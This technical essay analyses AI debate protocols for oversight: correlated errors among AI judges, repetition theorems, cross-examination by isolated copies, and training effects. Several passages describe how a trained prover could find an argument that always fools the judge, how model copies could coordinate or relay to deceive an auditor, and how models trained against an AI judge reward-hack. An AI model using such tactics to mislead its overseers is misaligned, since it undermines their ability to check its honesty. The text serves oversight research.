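Repeating a debate on the same question can reduce the error, but only if the verdicts do not go wrong together. Take nine verdicts, each wrong 20% of the time, and let the majority decide. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong is

Σ C(9, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(9−j), summed over j from 5 to 9,

which is about 0.0196.

| How the nine errors are related | Chance that the majority is wrong |
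|---|---|
| Independent | 2% |
| All nine always err together | 20% |
| Whenever any err, exactly five do | 36% |

In the last case, five randomly chosen judges err together 36% of the time, so each verdict is still wrong 20% of the time (0.36 × 5/9). The majority is wrong 36% of the time, so nine verdicts can be less reliable than one. No arrangement with the same error rate makes the majority wrong more often, because on average 1.8 of the nine verdicts are wrong and a wrong majority requires at least five. An attacker who could choose when the judges err would make exactly five err at a time.

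In measurements, AI judges have been much closer to the second row than to the first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. The majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if the models' errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and if their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected.

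Kohli converts the average correlation φ between two judges' errors into an effective number of judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, about 2.6. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (the randomness of the answers) made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. The three most strongly correlated pairs were models from different companies, so using several suppliers does not solve the problem.

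Kohli's models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer, better models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from a benchmark for judges. Each model picked the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the first three models alone reached 93.3%, so the effective number does not by itself predict accuracy.

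Hossain and colleagues also found that errors concentrated in a smaller group of judges can make the majority less reliable while the measured correlation falls. A developer who checks only the average correlation could miss a case like the one in the last row of the table.

Repeated runs of a single judge have the same problem. Hammond and Adam-Day ran their trained models ten times on each program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. If its errors were independent, a verifier with a 30% error rate would get about six programs in a million wrong all ten times. In their experiment, this happened often enough to be useful for comparing protocols. Most protocols had fewer such programs than a verifier working alone, and the version with two cooperating provers had the fewest.

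### When an honest debater keeps its guarantee

The product rule for interactive proofs provably applies to parallel debates if an honest debater can win a session against any opponent, however powerful, and plays each copy separately with fresh coins. Doubly-efficient debate and Li and colleagues' debate with a sensitivity check meet this condition on the debaters. The theorem also assumes that the judge's rulings follow the rules of the protocol.

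In the earlier example, where each debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, 300 debates are enough only because the judge is assumed to be infallible, so a single exposure proves dishonesty. If the judge instead wrongly ruled against an honest debater in 1% of debates, an honest debater would have a 95% chance of at least one such ruling over 300 debates. The developer would have to count exposures and set a threshold, and would need roughly 1,500 debates to separate honest debaters, with about 15 exposures, from dishonest ones, with about 38. If the judge makes the same mistake every time the same subclaim comes up, no number of debates is enough.

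When the opponent has limited computing power, the proof fails at the step that requires the opponent to work out the other copies' messages by itself. Parallel repetition still lowers the error exponentially, against ordinary computers, for the "simulatable" arguments that Huang and Kalai describe. In these arguments, an efficient algorithm can imitate the verifier's messages even if the verdict needs private information. In a debate, we can treat the judge and the honest debater together as the verifier. An opponent with about the same ability and the same information as the honest debater can imitate the honest debater's messages, so the theorem would seem to apply. It would not apply if the honest debater is much more capable, or if only the honest debater can use a search tool or read a private document.

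Private messages from the judge, as in Feige and Kilian's model, cause a similar problem. An opponent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from extra copies as long as the judge draws new questions for each. But if the judge picks one question out of ten and uses it in all 21 copies, an opponent who prepared for only one question has a 1/10 chance of winning every copy. If the judge reveals a private message during one copy, an opponent with limited computing power may be able to use it in another, as the echoing prover does with the verifiers' ciphertexts.

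Even where a theorem applies, its bound may be too weak to use. If the verifier accepts when at least t of the k copies succeed, Huang and Kalai's bound for quantum provers is about 2^(−c(t/k − s)²k/m²), where s is the soundness error of one copy, m is the number of messages and c is a constant. With s = 0.2, m = 10 and a majority rule, the exponent is −0.0009ck. If c were 1, it would take about 10,000 copies to bring the bound down to 0.2%. If the copies' verdicts were independent, nine would be enough to bring the error down to 2%.

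In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover–estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument keeps its guarantee in every copy of the debate, because the same strategy works against every estimator. But the honest estimator's strategy depends on the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix the prover, then construct the estimator by playing the prover against itself. Even with three subclaims, their bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 512.

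In interleaved sessions, the prover's behaviour in one session can depend on what the estimators do in the others. A designer would therefore have to build the estimator to work against an opponent that includes copies of it, and the estimator would need at least 512 times its own computing power, which is impossible. The proof does not extend to this case, although nobody has published an attack.

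### Messages between sessions

The echoing prover and the relaying attacker both need a live channel between sessions. Copies of a model answering in several sessions may not have one, because each copy starts from the same weights and reads only its own transcript.

Copies of a model can still coordinate without exchanging messages. Alice and Bob win both of two copies of Feige's two-player game half the time by agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem about two cooperating provers allows the provers to share a strategy and even a random signal before the session starts, but not to exchange messages once it has begun. Two copies of one model meet this condition unless they share a memory or a folder of files, or one copy reads several transcripts at once.

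Relaying does not make a judge accept a false answer, because the relayed answer comes from an honest prover. Relaying matters only when the session is meant to show who produced the answer. Suppose an auditor questions a company's model to check that customers receive the version that passed a safety test. In a form of the mafia fraud with the auditor as the jeweller, the company could forward the questions to the tested version while customers use another one.

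Non-malleable proofs prevent a similar fraud by building the session's name into the proof. An answer in ordinary language lacks this protection because the company can reword it. This is only an analogy, since no theorem about debate covers the case.

### Cross-examination by isolated copies

One debate rule depends on running several copies of a model that cannot communicate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed it to deal with ambiguity in *Writeup*, a 2020 account of debates between people at OpenAI. One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater claimed that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement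 would make the water spill, but there is none. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and the honest debater had too few characters to explain the trick to the judge.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim.

1. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
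2. If the copy says that it does not, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling.
3. If the copy says that it does, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.
4. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge both.

The copy cannot pick the convenient meaning because it does not know which step the honest debater will attack. If each of ten copies chooses one of the two meanings at random, they all agree with probability 2 × 2^−10, or 1 in 512, so the honest debater almost always gets a contradiction. If the copies could read the later debate or send one another a single bit, all ten would give whichever answer helps at that moment.

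Barnes and colleagues proved that, for debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose true statements have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Interactive proofs with two provers who cannot communicate also reach NEXP. In a long computation, the memory at each step may be too large for the judge to read, so a dishonest debater can change its account of that memory during the debate. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask an isolated copy of the opponent for one bit of the memory, which forces the opponent to keep its account consistent.

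Barnes and colleagues reported that the rule seemed to help in practice, but they had tested it only in debates between people. They also worried that it might make training unstable, because a debater has to be unpredictable to a copy of itself on the other side while agreeing with the copies on its own side. They compared this to rock–paper–scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates must make the same move. They thought this game has no equilibrium.

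Isolation is also hard to enforce with people. In one proposed version, a partner who has left the room returns to answer the same question, and another partner reads the debate to judge whether the answers match. A reader pointed out that a team could request this check just to pass information to its partner.

Prover–estimator debate also uses isolation. In the last round, the prover answers a question that a human can check, without seeing the rest of the debate. If it could see the rest, it might fit its answer to the bet it has just placed on the estimator's error.

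### Learning from earlier sessions

Even isolated copies of a model can learn from one another if the developer updates the model between sessions. A model trained on 999 debates brings information from all of them to the next, much as a verifier with an auxiliary input brings records of its earlier sessions. This information could help a verifier learn the prover's secret, while in oversight it could help the model mislead the judge.

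A guarantee that holds against every possible prover also covers a trained one. The guarantee for prover–estimator debate can also hold for a trained prover if the sessions run one after another. The theorem allows any distribution of questions, so the record of earlier sessions can count as part of the question. The developer then has to construct a new estimator for each updated prover. Treating the record this way doesn't work for interleaved sessions, because the record changes during the debate.

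The closest cryptographic analogy to a judge with a fixed blind spot is a verifier that reuses one secret. In Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor's example, a prover that learns the factors of the verifier's number in one session can pass all later ones. Suppose a prover has a 1% chance per session of discovering an argument that always fools the judge, and uses it from then on. Over 1,000 sessions, the judge would give about 900 wrong verdicts on average, compared with 10 if each discovery worked in only one session.

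Experiments show a milder version of this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports on language models trained to solve mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. When one model trained alone, its rewards from the judge kept rising, but its share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to argue against each other reduced the problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained on their own verdicts without reference answers and concluded that such verdicts do not reliably indicate correctness.

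### A trained model and a human judge

The cryptographic counterexamples prove only that no theorem covers every protocol, so they don't predict how a trained model will behave. They use specially designed protocols and attackers who know exactly which message to copy, and a debater trained on ordinary questions may have no reason to find a similar attack. But training does search for whatever wins, as the experiments with AI judges show, and shared errors weaken a majority vote even without an attacker.

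Training can also fail to produce the honest player the theorems require. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in prover–estimator games, and the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or on equilibria that conveyed no information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can check whether training has succeeded by looking at the prover's average payoff, which falls below a known threshold when the prover cannot find stable arguments. But a prover can also earn a high payoff by exploiting a weak estimator, so this check works only if the estimator plays nearly as well as the theorem assumes.

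Another objection is that human judgement varies, since two people may disagree about the same question and one person may answer it differently on another day. One reply is to model the judge as a random source. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) does this for doubly-efficient debate, where the verifier settles a disputed step by consulting a stochastic oracle, which answers with fixed probabilities.

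Chen and colleagues reply that a result that a few human errors could overturn is not very meaningful, and suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. That works better if people err more independently than models do. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panels. But the human panels had ten members while the AI panels had nine, and Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing answers from the same pool that defined the correct answer.

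Neither reply covers a judge who changes between sessions. If a person reads one persuasive debate and then judges the next one differently, the sessions are no longer independent, and the product rule fails even for debaters with unlimited computing power. Giving each copy of a debate to a different person would remove this dependence, but not the errors people share.

### Which results carry over

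| Result | Condition for transfer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge can fail in parallel and concurrent sessions | The scheme promises secrecy | Irrelevant to debate. Theorem for cryptographic proofs about models. Open for neural proofs. |
| Zero-knowledge lasts over sequential sessions if the definition includes auxiliary input | The verifier and the simulator receive the same outside information | Neural proofs lack this. For a few sessions on one statement, they seem safe without it. |
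| Parallel repetition lowers the error of proofs | The honest debater's guarantee holds against every opponent, and the judge's errors are independent | Theorem for the debaters in some schemes. Measurements contradict independence for AI judges. |
| Parallel repetition can fail for arguments | The opponent has limited power, and other sessions contain messages that it could not produce | Possible for prover–estimator debate, but no known attack. |
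| A middle party can relay a proof | The session is meant to show who produced the answer | Analogy. It matters for audits, not for the truth of an answer. |
| Provers who cannot communicate can prove more | Copies see neither the later debate nor one another's answers | Theorem for cross-examination with unlimited debaters. Tested only with people. |
| A verifier that reuses a secret gains nothing from repetition | The judge has a stable blind spot that training can find | Analogy, supported by experiments with AI judges. |
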